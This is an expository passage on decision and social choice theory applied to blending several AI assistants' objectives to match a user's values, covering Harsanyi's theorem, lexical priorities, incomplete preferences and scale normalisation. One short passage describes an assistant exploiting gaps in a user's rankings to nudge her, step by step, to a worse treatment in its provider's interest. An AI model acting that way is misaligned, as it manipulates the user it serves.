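Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, propose a different formula. They start from another of Harsanyi's arguments for utilitarianism, in which an impartial observer ranks policies as if she didn't know which member of society she would turn out to be. Their rule, generalised utilitarianism, transforms each person's expected utility before adding:

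w₁φ₁(U₁) + w₂φ₂(U₂)

If φ₁ and φ₂ are both square roots and the weights are equal, the toss scores 0.71 and each gift scores 0.5. Karni's example has the same numbers, but there the square root is part of each person's own utility function, so the total is still a weighted sum. Here AI 1 and AI 2 each score the toss at 0.5 and Alice applies the square root herself, so no weighted blend of their objectives reproduces the result. The rule can use a different transformation for each person, which lets it reflect different attitudes to risk as well as fairness.

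Grant and colleagues also show that if the observer is indifferent between chance over who she will be and chance over what will happen, she must use a plain weighted sum, which ignores both fairness and differences in people's attitudes to risk. Under some further conditions this holds even without assuming independence, provided that a toss between equally good policies is never worse than the policies. Harsanyi's remark about nature's lottery suggests treating the two kinds of chance alike, but it gives Alice no reason to give up the toss, because she has no prospect of turning out to be AI 1 or AI 2.

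The economist Marc Fleurbaey raised an objection that applies to generalised utilitarianism too. Suppose that, instead of transplanting the kidney, Alice can give both patients a new treatment that each assistant scores at 0.5. The toss also gives each assistant an expected utility of 0.5, so the rule ranks the two options equally. But however the toss lands, only one patient gets the kidney, so someone who cares about equality might prefer the new treatment.

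Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, study the alternative that Fleurbaey proposed. For each possible outcome, it finds the equal level of utility that would be just as good as the actual, unequal levels. It then averages those levels over the outcomes. With the same square root, it gives the scores in the last column here:

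| | AI 1 | AI 2 | Equal blend | Generalised utilitarian | Fleurbaey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney to patient 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Kidney to patient 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| New treatment for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

If Alice followed Fleurbaey's rule, she would satisfy independence and have a utility function, but she would see no value in the toss. She would also fail the unanimity condition, because both systems are indifferent between the toss and the new treatment, while she prefers the treatment by 0.25. The nearest blend therefore differs from her utilities by up to 0.125.

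Each rule therefore satisfies one of Harsanyi's premises and violates another. The generalised utilitarian rule violates independence by favouring equal chances, and Fleurbaey's rule violates unanimity by favouring equal results. Grant and colleagues prove that, with at least three people and under mild conditions on how varied their preferences are, only utilitarian rules belong to both families.

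A non-linear rule can describe Alice's values accurately and still be less useful to her than a blend, because even a perfect quadratic fit wouldn't justify relying on Collina and colleagues' results on competition.

### Assistants with their own attitudes to risk

Bradley and Stefánsson look for a way to keep the weighted sum by changing the assumptions about individuals. Expected utility theory can account for caution about money. Someone who prefers $4 for certain to an even chance of $10 or nothing may get less from each extra dollar. But if an outcome is worth 1 and its absence 0, the theory makes a 50% chance of it worth exactly 0.5, so it can't represent someone who dislikes or enjoys risk for its own sake.

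The common preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds, shown in the Ellsberg paradox, also conflicts with expected utility theory. Philosophers who think that such attitudes can be rational have proposed other theories. In rank-dependent utility theory, the value of a lottery is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement in utility multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that improvement. Lara Buchak has defended a version in which cautious people give each improvement less weight than its probability.

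The theory doesn't explain Diamond's preference if we apply it to Alice. She considers the allocations that the toss might produce equally good, so she faces no risk to which a special attitude could apply.

If r(p) = p² for both patients, the toss looks worse than giving the kidney to one of them outright. A 50% chance of the kidney is worth 0.25 to each patient, or 0.5 in total, while an outright gift is worth 1 in total. Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a version based on people's observed choices, in which small chances count for more than their probability and large ones for less. A planner who added up these values might hold a lottery among three patients but give something up to avoid one between two.

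Bradley and Stefánsson prefer their own theory, chance-sensitive utility, in which having a chance is itself a good. Like money, it can be worth less and less as a person gets more of it, so the first half of a chance is worth more than the second. Two half chances are then worth more in total than one certainty, and even a planner who only adds up people's good will toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that they didn't invent the assumption just to justify fair lotteries, because the theory also explains the Ellsberg paradox.

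Their more general result shows what a blend would need to favor the toss. If a planner respects unanimous judgments about individual prospects, and the people all have the same attitude to risk, she prefers the toss exactly when she is more averse to inequality than they are to risk. For example, suppose Ann and Bob each regard half a chance of $100 as equal to $50 for certain. Tossing a coin for the $100 is then as good as giving both of them $50. If the planner thinks that giving one of them $100 outright is only as good as giving both $40, she should toss the coin.

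A blend of AI objectives only adds, so it has no aversion to inequality of its own. It can prefer the toss only if the AI systems score half a chance of the kidney at more than 0.5. Two insurers' assistants may have little reason to do that. An insurer with thousands of patients can expect its wins and losses to average out, so half a chance of a transplant is worth about half a transplant to it. Ordinary reinforcement learning also trains a model to earn the highest average reward, which favours treating half a chance as half the value unless the reward depends on the procedure.

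Bradley and Stefánsson hold that having a chance is good for a person whether or not that person wants it, so a planner should count it even for people who don't care about chances. Alice can't use this argument, because if neither AI system promotes fair chances, the benefit to the patients doesn't enter the blend.

Even if both systems value chances in this way, their blend might not favour the lottery Alice wants. Suppose AI 1 scores a procedure at the square root of patient 1's chance, while AI 2 scores it at patient 2's chance. With equal weights, giving the kidney to patient 1 for certain scores the same as giving it to patient 2 for certain, but the lottery that scores highest gives patient 1 a 25% chance and patient 2 a 75% chance. For an even toss to score highest, Alice would have to give AI 1 about 1.41 times the weight of AI 2, and the blend would then rank giving the kidney to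 patient 1 above giving it to patient 2.

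## Absolute limits and values that cannot be ranked

Someone can satisfy independence and still have no utility function. She might refuse any risk of a particular harm, which violates continuity, or be unable to rank some pairs of options, which violates completeness.

### Refusing any risk of betrayal

Suppose Alice keeps notes on her patients' mental health, and a patient might lose his job if his employer saw them. Alice would consider that a betrayal, and she would not accept any chance of it for any amount of convenience. When two ways of keeping notes carry the same chance of betrayal, she picks the more convenient one.

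AI 1 scores only convenience, from 0 to 1. AI 2 scores 1 if the notes stay private and 0 if the employer sees them. Leaving out the constant, a blend gives a secure method with no convenience a score of w₂. It gives a method with the greatest convenience and a probability p of betrayal a score of w₁ + (1 − p)w₂. The risky method scores higher whenever

w₁ + (1 − p)w₂ > w₂, which means p < w₁/w₂

If w₂ is a thousand times w₁, the risky method scores higher at any probability below one in a thousand. Raising w₂ lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. Setting w₁ to zero would remove the threshold, but the blend would then give two equally safe methods the same score, even though Alice prefers the more convenient one.

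*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) calls this attitude "Safety First" and shows that it violates continuity. Alice prefers convenient, private notes to inconvenient, private ones, and prefers both to a betrayal. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes be as good for her as the middle one. But she finds the gamble worse than the middle outcome if it carries any chance of betrayal, and better if it carries none, so the two are never equal.

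Alice still satisfies the unanimity condition. If both systems rank x at least as high as y, then x carries no greater chance of betrayal, and if the chances are equal, x is at least as convenient on average, so Alice also ranks x at least as high. The two systems' objectives cover everything she cares about here, and a blend fails only because she has no utility function for it to match.

Without lotteries, each method would either certainly lead to a betrayal or certainly not, and any w₂ larger than w₁ would put all the methods in Alice's order. A large enough w₂ also works for any finite list of lotteries. For example, if any two chances of betrayal on the list are either equal or at least one in a million apart, w₂ only has to be more than a million times w₁. But Alice would need to know the list in advance, and a provider could always offer her a lottery with a smaller risk.

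Such a large weight would also make the alignment error uninformative. On a scale from 0 to 1, all the differences in convenience would fit within one millionth, so a blend that ignored convenience would have an error of only half a millionth.

With infinitely many outcomes, a large weight can fail even without lotteries. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses the view that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death. If every headache counts equally, enough of them will outweigh any finite score for the death. We could score one headache at −1, two at −1½, three at −1¾ and so on, with the death at −2, but then a person's headache would matter less just because other people had headaches too.

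An infinite weight doesn't help either. In Smith's example, a doctor can choose among three medicines that all cure a deadly disease but carry a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a fatal reaction. If death scores minus infinity, all three medicines have the same expected score of minus infinity, although the last is plainly the best.

### Blends with ranked tiers

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that if someone satisfies every axiom except continuity, we can describe her preferences with a list of expected utilities instead of a single one. We compare two lists by the first entry that differs, as in a dictionary. This is called a lexicographic ordering.

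*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) sketches a proof that repeats the hyperplane step from the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. For each pair of lotteries where Alice prefers one to the other, the proof subtracts the probabilities in the worse lottery from those in the better one. The resulting vectors all lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin or on the hyperplane itself. The vectors on the hyperplane are ties at the first level, and a second hyperplane separates them in the same way. Each step removes at least one dimension, so with n outcomes there are at most n − 1 levels.

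A blend can have levels too. For Alice's notes, the top tier is AI 2's utility and the second tier is AI 1's, which counts only when the top tier is tied. Suppose she can use paper, software on her own computer, or an online service with a 0.08% chance of betrayal:

| | AI 1 | AI 2 | Ordinary blend, U₁ + 1,000U₂ | Tiered blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | (1, 0) |
| Own computer | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000.1 | (1, 0.1) |
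| Online service | 1 | 0.9992 | 1,000.2 | (0.9992, 1) |

The ordinary blend puts the online service first. The tiered blend puts it last and, like Alice, ranks her own computer above paper.

*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem that covers this case. Suppose Alice satisfies the other axioms and the unanimity condition, and there are finitely many AI systems, each with an ordinary utility function. Then a tiered blend matches her preferences. Each system has a list of weights, one for each tier, and a tier can include several systems. For example, if AI 3 scored only whether the patient survives, the top tier might be U₂ + 5U₃. Alice would then accept some risk of betrayal to save a life, but none for convenience.

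Shakerinava and colleagues compare lexicographic objectives with two more common approaches. An ordinary blend works like a penalty, lowering the score for each unit of risk. A constraint sets a maximum risk and ignores any differences below it. In their example, an agent has to reach a target on the far side of an unsafe area. With a penalty, or with a constraint that allows some risk, the agent cuts through it. With a lexicographic objective, the agent goes around. They acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that nobody would trade off against each other, which may be uncommon in practice.

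### The small risks people take every day

People take small risks of serious harm all the time. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the example of making toast, which could start a fire that kills someone else. Alice's paper notes aren't perfectly safe either, since a burglar could steal them and sell them to an employer. Once we count risks like this, two methods will almost never carry exactly the same chance of betrayal, so the second tier will almost never matter. Alice will have to choose the safest method, however inconvenient.

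Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every way of handling such risks has a serious problem. Alice's rule is absurdly demanding if it forbids all risk of betrayal, and it will hardly ever apply if it forbids only certain betrayal. The remaining option is to set a threshold below which she may weigh the risk against other things. Suppose she sets it at 0.1%. She may then put one patient's notes online, at a 0.08% risk of betraying that patient, and she may do the same for another patient. But she may not do both, because the chance of betraying at least one of them is about 0.16%. Huemer objects that if each act is permissible whether or not she performs the other, doing both should be permissible too.

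An ordinary blend avoids this inconsistency because it lets enough convenience make up for betrayals, a trade-off Alice rejects. With the weights in the table, putting one patient's notes online scores 0.2 higher than using paper, and doing it for two patients scores 0.4 higher. For a thousand patients the difference is 200, although the chance of at least one betrayal is about 55% if the risks are independent.

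Smith's solution combines tiers with a rule for ignoring negligible risks. He credits both ideas to Chad Lee-Stronach, whose *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) also describes ignoring small enough chances as a way for absolute rules to give guidance. Smith defines negligible risks by how abnormal an event would be rather than how improbable, so that they don't add up to a serious risk. A burglar who sells medical notes to employers may be abnormal enough to ignore however many patients Alice has. But with enough patients such a burglary becomes likely, and a doctor who cares about her patients might reasonably want to count it.

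Defenders of absolute rules can also answer that the rules govern acts, not the probabilities of outcomes. "Never betray a patient" may forbid Alice from deliberately handing over the notes without forbidding her from keeping notes that someone might steal. Huemer discusses a similar principle for war, which forbids a pilot from targeting civilians but permits an attack on a military target even if the pilot expects it to kill some civilians. The pilot can know what the attack is meant to do without being sure that no civilian will die.

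If Alice's rule works like this, an ordinary blend may be enough. Each of her options either is a deliberate betrayal or isn't, so the probability of betrayal is always 0 or 1, and w₂ only has to be larger than w₁. AI 2 would have to score what Alice does rather than whether the notes leak. It can do this because an outcome includes her action.

Huemer replies that people can be unsure what kind of act they are performing. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) discusses a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. Only shooting the skier can save them, but nobody knows whether the skier is causing the avalanche on purpose. The shooter would be killing deliberately, but the person killed may or may not be innocent. Similarly, a caller might tell Alice that he is a patient's brother and has permission to see the notes. If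 he is lying, Alice would betray the patient by giving him the notes.

Alice could adopt a rule that depends only on her own conduct, such as never sharing notes without checking that the patient agrees. That would remove most of the uncertainty, though she would still have to decide how much checking is enough. A large finite weight seems a good approximation for such rules, but it is a poor one if she refuses every risk, however small.

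### Options that Alice cannot rank

Suppose a patient with advanced cancer asks Alice whether to have chemotherapy, which would probably extend his life, or palliative care, which would make his remaining time more comfortable. Alice can't say that either is better.

Alice can't rank chemotherapy against palliative care, but she doesn't consider them equally good either. If she did, any improvement to one of them, however slight, would make it the better choice. Suppose a new drug slightly reduces the nausea that chemotherapy causes. Alice prefers chemotherapy with the drug to chemotherapy without it, but she still can't rank chemotherapy with the drug against palliative care.

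This is the small-improvement argument. The philosopher Joseph Raz took this pattern as the mark of options that we can't compare. Ruth Chang agrees that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good, but argues that they can still be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par", so completeness fails on her view too.

Critics object that a person who can't rank two treatments for a patient may not know which is better. If so, the right weights exist and she is uncertain about them, which is a different problem. But she might know exactly how long the patient would live with each treatment and how he would feel, and still be unable to rank them.

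### A range of weights

One set of weights can't represent this Alice, because any blend ranks every pair of options or scores them equally. A range of weights can. Suppose AI 1's objective is length of life and AI 2's is comfort. Alice gives AI 1 a weight of w and AI 2 a weight of 1 − w, and she regards every w from 0.4 to 0.6 as acceptable. She ranks x at least as high as y only if x scores at least as high as y for every w in that range. Scores change in a straight line as w changes, so when we compare two options we only need to check the ends of the range:

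| | AI 1 | AI 2 | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chemotherapy with the new drug | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Intensive chemotherapy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Reduced-dose chemotherapy | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Palliative care | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Palliative care scores higher than ordinary chemotherapy at one end and lower at the other, so Alice can't rank them. Adding the new drug raises chemotherapy's score at both ends, but she still can't rank it against palliative care, as in the small-improvement argument.

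The range still determines Alice's preference in some cases where the systems disagree. AI 1 prefers intensive chemotherapy to ordinary chemotherapy and AI 2 prefers the reverse, but ordinary chemotherapy scores higher at both ends of the range, so Alice prefers it.

Alice can also rule out the reduced dose, although no other single treatment scores higher at both ends. A coin toss between palliative care and chemotherapy with the new drug scores 0.565 at one end and 0.56 at the other, while the reduced dose scores only 0.54. At least one of those two treatments is therefore better than the reduced dose for every acceptable weight. Only those two remain, and her values don't rank one above the other.

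Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) show when such a description is possible in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*. They build on an earlier result that a set of utility functions can represent preferences that lack completeness but satisfy the other axioms, with a slightly stronger form of continuity. Someone with these preferences ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high an expected utility as y.

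Now suppose the AI systems have ordinary utility functions and Alice has a set of them. By the theorem, she satisfies the unanimity condition if and only if her preferences correspond to the functions

w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c

for some convex set of weights and constants, with no negative weights. Convex means that if two lists of weights and constants belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. If every non-negative list of weights is in the set, Alice ranks x at least as high as y only when all the systems do. A single list, apart from rescaling, is Harsanyi's original case.

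An undecided person fails this test if she can't decide about a ranking that all the systems share, even though she contradicts the systems less often. Suppose both systems rank chemotherapy at home above palliative care in hospital, but Alice hesitates because of the strain on the patient's wife, which neither system scores. No range of weights can represent her hesitation.

### When the AI systems are undecided too

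The AI systems' objectives may also not rank some pairs of options. Danan and colleagues allow for this by giving each system its own set of utility functions. Under a technical condition, the unanimity condition then means that each of Alice's utility functions is a blend of one function from each system's set. Alice can rank pairs that the systems do not, and she may even have a complete ranking when none of them does.

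The unanimity condition doesn't apply when one system prefers y to x and another can't compare them. Still, neither system ranks x at least as high as y. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) studies a condition that preserves this agreement. If no system ranks x at least as high as y, Alice must not do so either, though she may leave the two unranked.

They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every way of choosing one utility function from each system's set, some blend of the chosen functions with at least one nonzero weight is in Alice's set. The proof assumes that there are two outcomes, such as recovery and death, that all the systems' functions rank in the same order.

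Danan and colleagues ask whether each of Alice's utility functions is a blend of the systems' functions. Kurata and Nakamura ask the converse, whether every combination of the systems' functions contributes to one of hers. If both conditions hold and all the systems share the same set of functions, Alice must have that set too.

That requirement is attractive for a society, since a planner shouldn't ignore doubts that every citizen shares, but Alice doesn't have to defer to doubts that all the AI systems share. If AI 1 and AI 2 are both undecided between length of life and comfort and she has made up her mind, she may violate Kurata and Nakamura's condition even though a blend matches her perfectly. The condition is more useful to her as a safeguard. If it holds, some blend will match at least one of the utility functions she finds acceptable, however providers later settle what their systems'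 objectives left open.

When every system has a complete ranking, there is only one combination to consider, so the condition requires just that at least one of Alice's utility functions be a blend, which is much weaker than a match. If Alice is undecided between a utility function that a blend can reproduce and one that values privacy, which no system scores, she meets this condition but may still fail the unanimity condition.

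McCarthy and colleagues describe someone whose preferences violate both continuity and completeness. She can't rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, but she prefers two units of either to one of the other. Money only breaks ties. In a tiered blend, the top tier would use every weight on fame from one-third to two-thirds, with the rest on love, and the second tier would be money.

### Choosing when the weights disagree

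Alice can use a range of weights to rule out some treatments, but not to choose among the rest. An assistant that recommends only palliative care, or only chemotherapy with the new drug, has in effect picked a narrower range for her, and its provider's interests might determine which range it picks.

A provider could also exploit the gap. Suppose Alice has chosen chemotherapy with the new drug. An assistant suggests palliative care, and she agrees because she doesn't consider it worse. The assistant then suggests chemotherapy without the drug, and she agrees for the same reason. She now has a treatment that is worse than her first choice for every weight in her range.

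She can prevent this by remembering what she has turned down and refusing any option she ranks below it. Her choices then depend on her past choices as well as on the options in front of her. An adviser that sees only the latest choice couldn't apply this rule, even if it knew her range of weights exactly.

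## What the weights mean when each objective has its own scale

When Alice was choosing between chemotherapy and palliative care, she gave a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 to AI 1, whose objective was length of life, and the rest to AI 2, whose objective was comfort. This split is roughly even only on the scales the two objectives happen to use. If AI 2's provider multiplied all its scores by ten, Alice would need only a tenth of the old weight on AI 2 to express the same values. Her weight on AI 1 would then be between 87% and 94% of the total.

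For the same reason, "Alice is 70% AI 1" means nothing until we know the scales. If we multiply AI 2's scores by ten, the same Alice is 96% AI 1, and if we multiply AI 1's scores by ten instead, she is 19% AI 1. She ranks lotteries the same way in all three cases.

A person's choices among gambles reveal how strong her preferences are relative to each other, but not relative to anyone else's. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison.

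### What the scales can change

Nascimento notes that rescaling the AI systems' utility functions doesn't change whether a blend matches Alice or how large the alignment error is. Rescaling Alice's utility function does change the error, but we can avoid this by dividing the error by the range of her scores. In the four-drug example with two assistants, the error of 0.025 was 5% of her range of 0.5. This percentage still depends on which outcomes we include. Suppose we add a fatal reaction with a score of −9.4 for both Alice and the nearest blend. Her range is now 10, so the error falls to 0.25% of it, although the blend's scores for the four drugs are as far from hers as before. A relative error is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know the best and worst outcomes.

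The AI systems' scales affect whether weights that add up to one are enough. Halving the scores of AI 1 and AI 2 raised the weights Alice needed. Collina and colleagues allow any scores from 0 to 1, but AI 1's scores for the original three drugs cover only 0.6 of that scale, and AI 2's only 0.5. Stretching both to run from 0 to 1 lowers the weights in Alice's exact match from 0.375 and 0.25 to 0.225 and 0.125.

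No permitted choice of scales gives this blend a smaller total weight. So where Collina and colleagues' error bounds grow with the total weight, Alice can tighten them by first stretching every system's scores to the full scale. This wouldn't help with the dying patient, because his two assistants' scores already covered the full scale and still needed weights of five.

Whether equal weights match Alice's values depends entirely on the objectives' scales. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, units are arbitrary, so we can build the weights into them and turn any weighted sum into an unweighted one. For example, if we multiply AI 1's scores by 0.7 and AI 2's by 0.3, adding the rescaled scores with equal weights gives 0.7U₁ + 0.3U₂.

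The plain average of the three sponsored assistants matched Alice because we wrote each assistant's scores as her own score plus a bonus, which put them all in her units. Someone who knew only the assistants' preferences might stretch each one's scores to run from 0 to 1:

| | AI 1 | AI 2 | AI 3 | Average | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Drug 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
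| Drug 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

The average now gives a coin toss between drugs 1 and 3 a score of 0.60, higher than drug 2's, but Alice prefers drug 2 to the coin toss. This mismatch comes mostly from AI 3, whose original scores differed by only 0.1, because stretching multiplied that difference by ten. To match Alice's preferences on these scales, the weights have to be in the ratio 6 : 5 : 1.

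### Weights as exchange rates

A weight converts an AI system's units into Alice's. If AI 1's scores run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, its weight is how much Alice's score rises when AI 1's score goes from 0 to 1 and the other systems' scores stay the same.

Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's sum compares one person's good with another's, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe three positions. John Broome argued that the theorem assumes such comparisons are possible. Richard Jeffrey argued that we can derive them from a fair social ranking and the individuals' own rankings. Jacob Nebel holds that the theorem neither assumes nor implies them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Nebel, because the theorem adds up moral value, not the individuals' own goods.

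Nebel's position fits Alice's case well. A shopper can add the price of a metre of cloth to the price of a kilo of rice without comparing lengths with masses. Similarly, Alice can add w₁U₁ to w₂U₂ without deciding whether AI 1 cares more than AI 2, because both amounts are in her own units.

If she wants a figure that doesn't depend on anyone's scale, she can take a particular choice and multiply each system's weight by the difference in its scores. With four drugs and three assistants, the only exact weights were 5/14, 4/14 and 2/14. They divide Alice's preferences as follows:

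| | Alice's difference | From AI 1 | From AI 2 | From AI 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 over drug 4 | 0.5 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Drug 2 over drug 4 | 0.4 | 36% | 50% | 14% |

Rescaling any of the utility functions, including Alice's, doesn't change these percentages. But AI 1's share is different in each row, and it would be negative for a choice in which AI 1 disagreed with Alice, so no single percentage describes how much AI 1's objective contributes to Alice's values.

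### Sen's objection and the replies

Harsanyi wanted his weighted sum to be a sum of well-being. Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people choose among gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with an example in which each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other has none, the total is about 3.2. A society that adds utilities prefers the equal division, although total well-being is the same. It satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises without being utilitarian. Sen concluded that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only a linear formula.

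Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, developed the criticism by arguing that even the linear formula has no significance, because it comes from an arbitrary choice of how to represent preferences. For example, if expected utilities are never negative, their squares rank all lotteries in the same order, but society's formula becomes a weighted sum of square roots when it is written in terms of those squares.

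Sen also complained that Harsanyi's weights depend on the utility functions he starts with, whereas classical utilitarians always count everyone equally. Mongin answered in 1994 by considering rules that produce a social ranking for every possible combination of individual utility functions. He assumed that each ranking obeys the axioms and respects unanimity, and that the ranking of two options depends only on individuals' utilities for those two. Under these assumptions, the same weights apply to every combination. If exchanging two people's utility functions must also leave the social ranking unchanged, the weights are equal.

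Mongin left open whether the utilities measure strength of preference. He noted that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had called this interpretation a fallacy in 1957, and that the evidence was mostly against it. The reason he gave for keeping von Neumann–Morgenstern functions was that other representations lose information about people's attitudes to risk.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start with a classical utilitarian who already has an independent measure of each person's welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by its sum. They then assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. By his theorem, the utilitarian's ranking must also correspond to a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so the two sums must rank riskless outcomes in the same order. If people's welfare can vary continuously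 and independently, this is possible only when each person's utility is a linear function of their welfare. The square-root example fails because one sum ranks the two divisions equally and the other does not.

Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, though not necessarily with equal weights. A critic can still deny that the utilitarian's ranking extends to lotteries in this way. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) presents a similar choice. Under its axioms, von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities must coincide with a separate measure of utility, so anyone who thinks the two differ must reject an axiom.

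Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory, "well-being" had no exact scale that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility could misrepresent. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain this with her comparison to boxes, where "twice the size" could mean twice the side length or twice the volume, so we have to choose. But Greaves accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

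### Why the objection matters less for AI systems

The blend only has to reproduce Alice's preferences, so AI 1's utility function must describe what AI 1 will promote when the outcome is uncertain, but it needn't measure welfare. A von Neumann–Morgenstern function meets this requirement.

Alice also has a reason to use the linear formula that Weymark considers arbitrary. In equilibrium, no provider can raise its own expected utility by changing its strategy. Collina and colleagues write this condition as an inequality for each provider, multiply each inequality by that provider's weight, and add the results. The sum gives a conclusion about Alice because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. This step would fail if we replaced the providers' expected utilities with their squares.

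If a system's objective changes, its weight should change too, because the blend is meant to reproduce Alice's values.

Sen's objection still applies to Alice's own scores. Suppose that in a survey she rates how satisfied she would be with drugs 1, 2 and 3, and gives them 9, 6 and 4 out of ten. A coin toss between drugs 1 and 3 has an average rating of 6.5, higher than drug 2's, but Alice prefers drug 2 to the toss. A blend that reproduced her ratings perfectly would therefore wrongly rank the toss above drug 2. Researchers who want her utility function have to ask her about gambles too, or show that her ratings predict her choices among them.

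### Choosing a common scale

Alice's values determine her weights, so she needs no common scale for the AI systems. But a company that combines several assistants' advice before it knows the user's values has to set the weights some other way. It might want to give each assistant equal influence.

Suppose the company's combined ranking must respect unanimity, stay the same when any provider rescales its scores, and compare two treatments using only the systems' scores for those two. Mongin proved that the company must then follow a single system whenever that system has a strict preference. If two systems both had positive weights and disagreed about the treatments, rescaling one system's scores could reverse the result. To avoid such reversals without favouring one system, the company needs information about other outcomes.

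Relative utilitarianism scores each person's best outcome 1 and worst outcome 0, then adds the utilities with equal weights. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that this scaling prevents anyone from dominating the total by reporting enormous numbers. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, derive the rule by adding an axiom to Harsanyi's. Under this axiom, society must be indifferent between two lotteries if two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent.

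The best and worst outcomes could come from the available options or from everything possible. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example by David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we consider only these two options, each child scores the preferred one 1 and the other 0, so x wins by four to one. If we also include outcomes in which any one of the other four dies, the extra toy becomes a tiny fraction of each of their scales and y wins.

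The disadvantage of the wider scale is that the ranking depends on preferences about outcomes that nobody can currently choose. With the narrower scale, adding an option can change how two existing options compare.

Another method divides each utility function by its standard deviation, so that all of them have the same variance. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favours this method as the most plausible way to give everyone "equal say". The company would have to decide how much each outcome counts in the variance.

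It could also choose two reference outcomes and score them 1 and 0 for every system. Every system must prefer the outcome scored 1, so drugs 1 and 3 wouldn't work for the sponsored assistants, because AI 3 is indifferent between them.

Economists often use money as a fixed reference, and Peitler and Schlag show that this choice can affect which option comes out better. In their example, a firm can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The single price reduces students' total benefit from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so it is better by $11,250 overall. If we instead measure each group's benefit as a share of what it would gain if the product were free, the single price lowers students' share from 25% to about 6% and raises adults' from 25% to about 33%. By this measure, separate prices are better if the groups are the same size.

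### How an option nobody wants can change the choice

Suppose the company combines two assistants. AI 1 scores treatments by their medical benefit, and AI 2 scores them by how little they cost. At first there are three treatments. Then somebody adds a fourth, an experimental one that is very expensive and has no medical benefit.

| | Benefit (AI 1) | Cost | AI 2, three treatments | AI 2, four treatments |
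|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 1 | $8,000 | 0.3 | 0.93 |
| Standard | 0.4 | $1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Outdated | 0 | $11,000 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Experimental | 0 | $101,000 | – | 0 |

With three treatments, the company adds the scores and gets 1.3 for the intensive treatment and 1.4 for the standard one, so it recommends the standard treatment. Adding the experimental treatment changes these totals to 1.93 and 1.4, and the company recommends the intensive treatment instead. Nobody wants the experimental treatment, but including it makes AI 2's range ten times as wide, so the full medical benefit counts as much as $100,000 in savings rather than $10,000. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Kenneth Arrow noticed in 1951 that adding or removing such inferior options can affect this kind of scale.

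The other methods give these recommendations:

| Scale | Three treatments | Four treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Range from 0 to 1 | Standard | Intensive |
| Equal variance, all treatments counted equally | Standard | Intensive |
| Standard = 1, outdated = 0 | Intensive | Intensive |
| Intensive = 1, outdated = 0 | Standard | Standard |

Equal variance can limit the effect of an extreme option if the company gives that option little importance. Here the recommendation stays the same if the experimental treatment counts for less than about one part in 1,600 and the other three share the rest equally. With the range method, an extreme option has its full effect no matter how unlikely it is. Fixed references avoid the problem, but the recommendation then depends on which pair of references the company picks.

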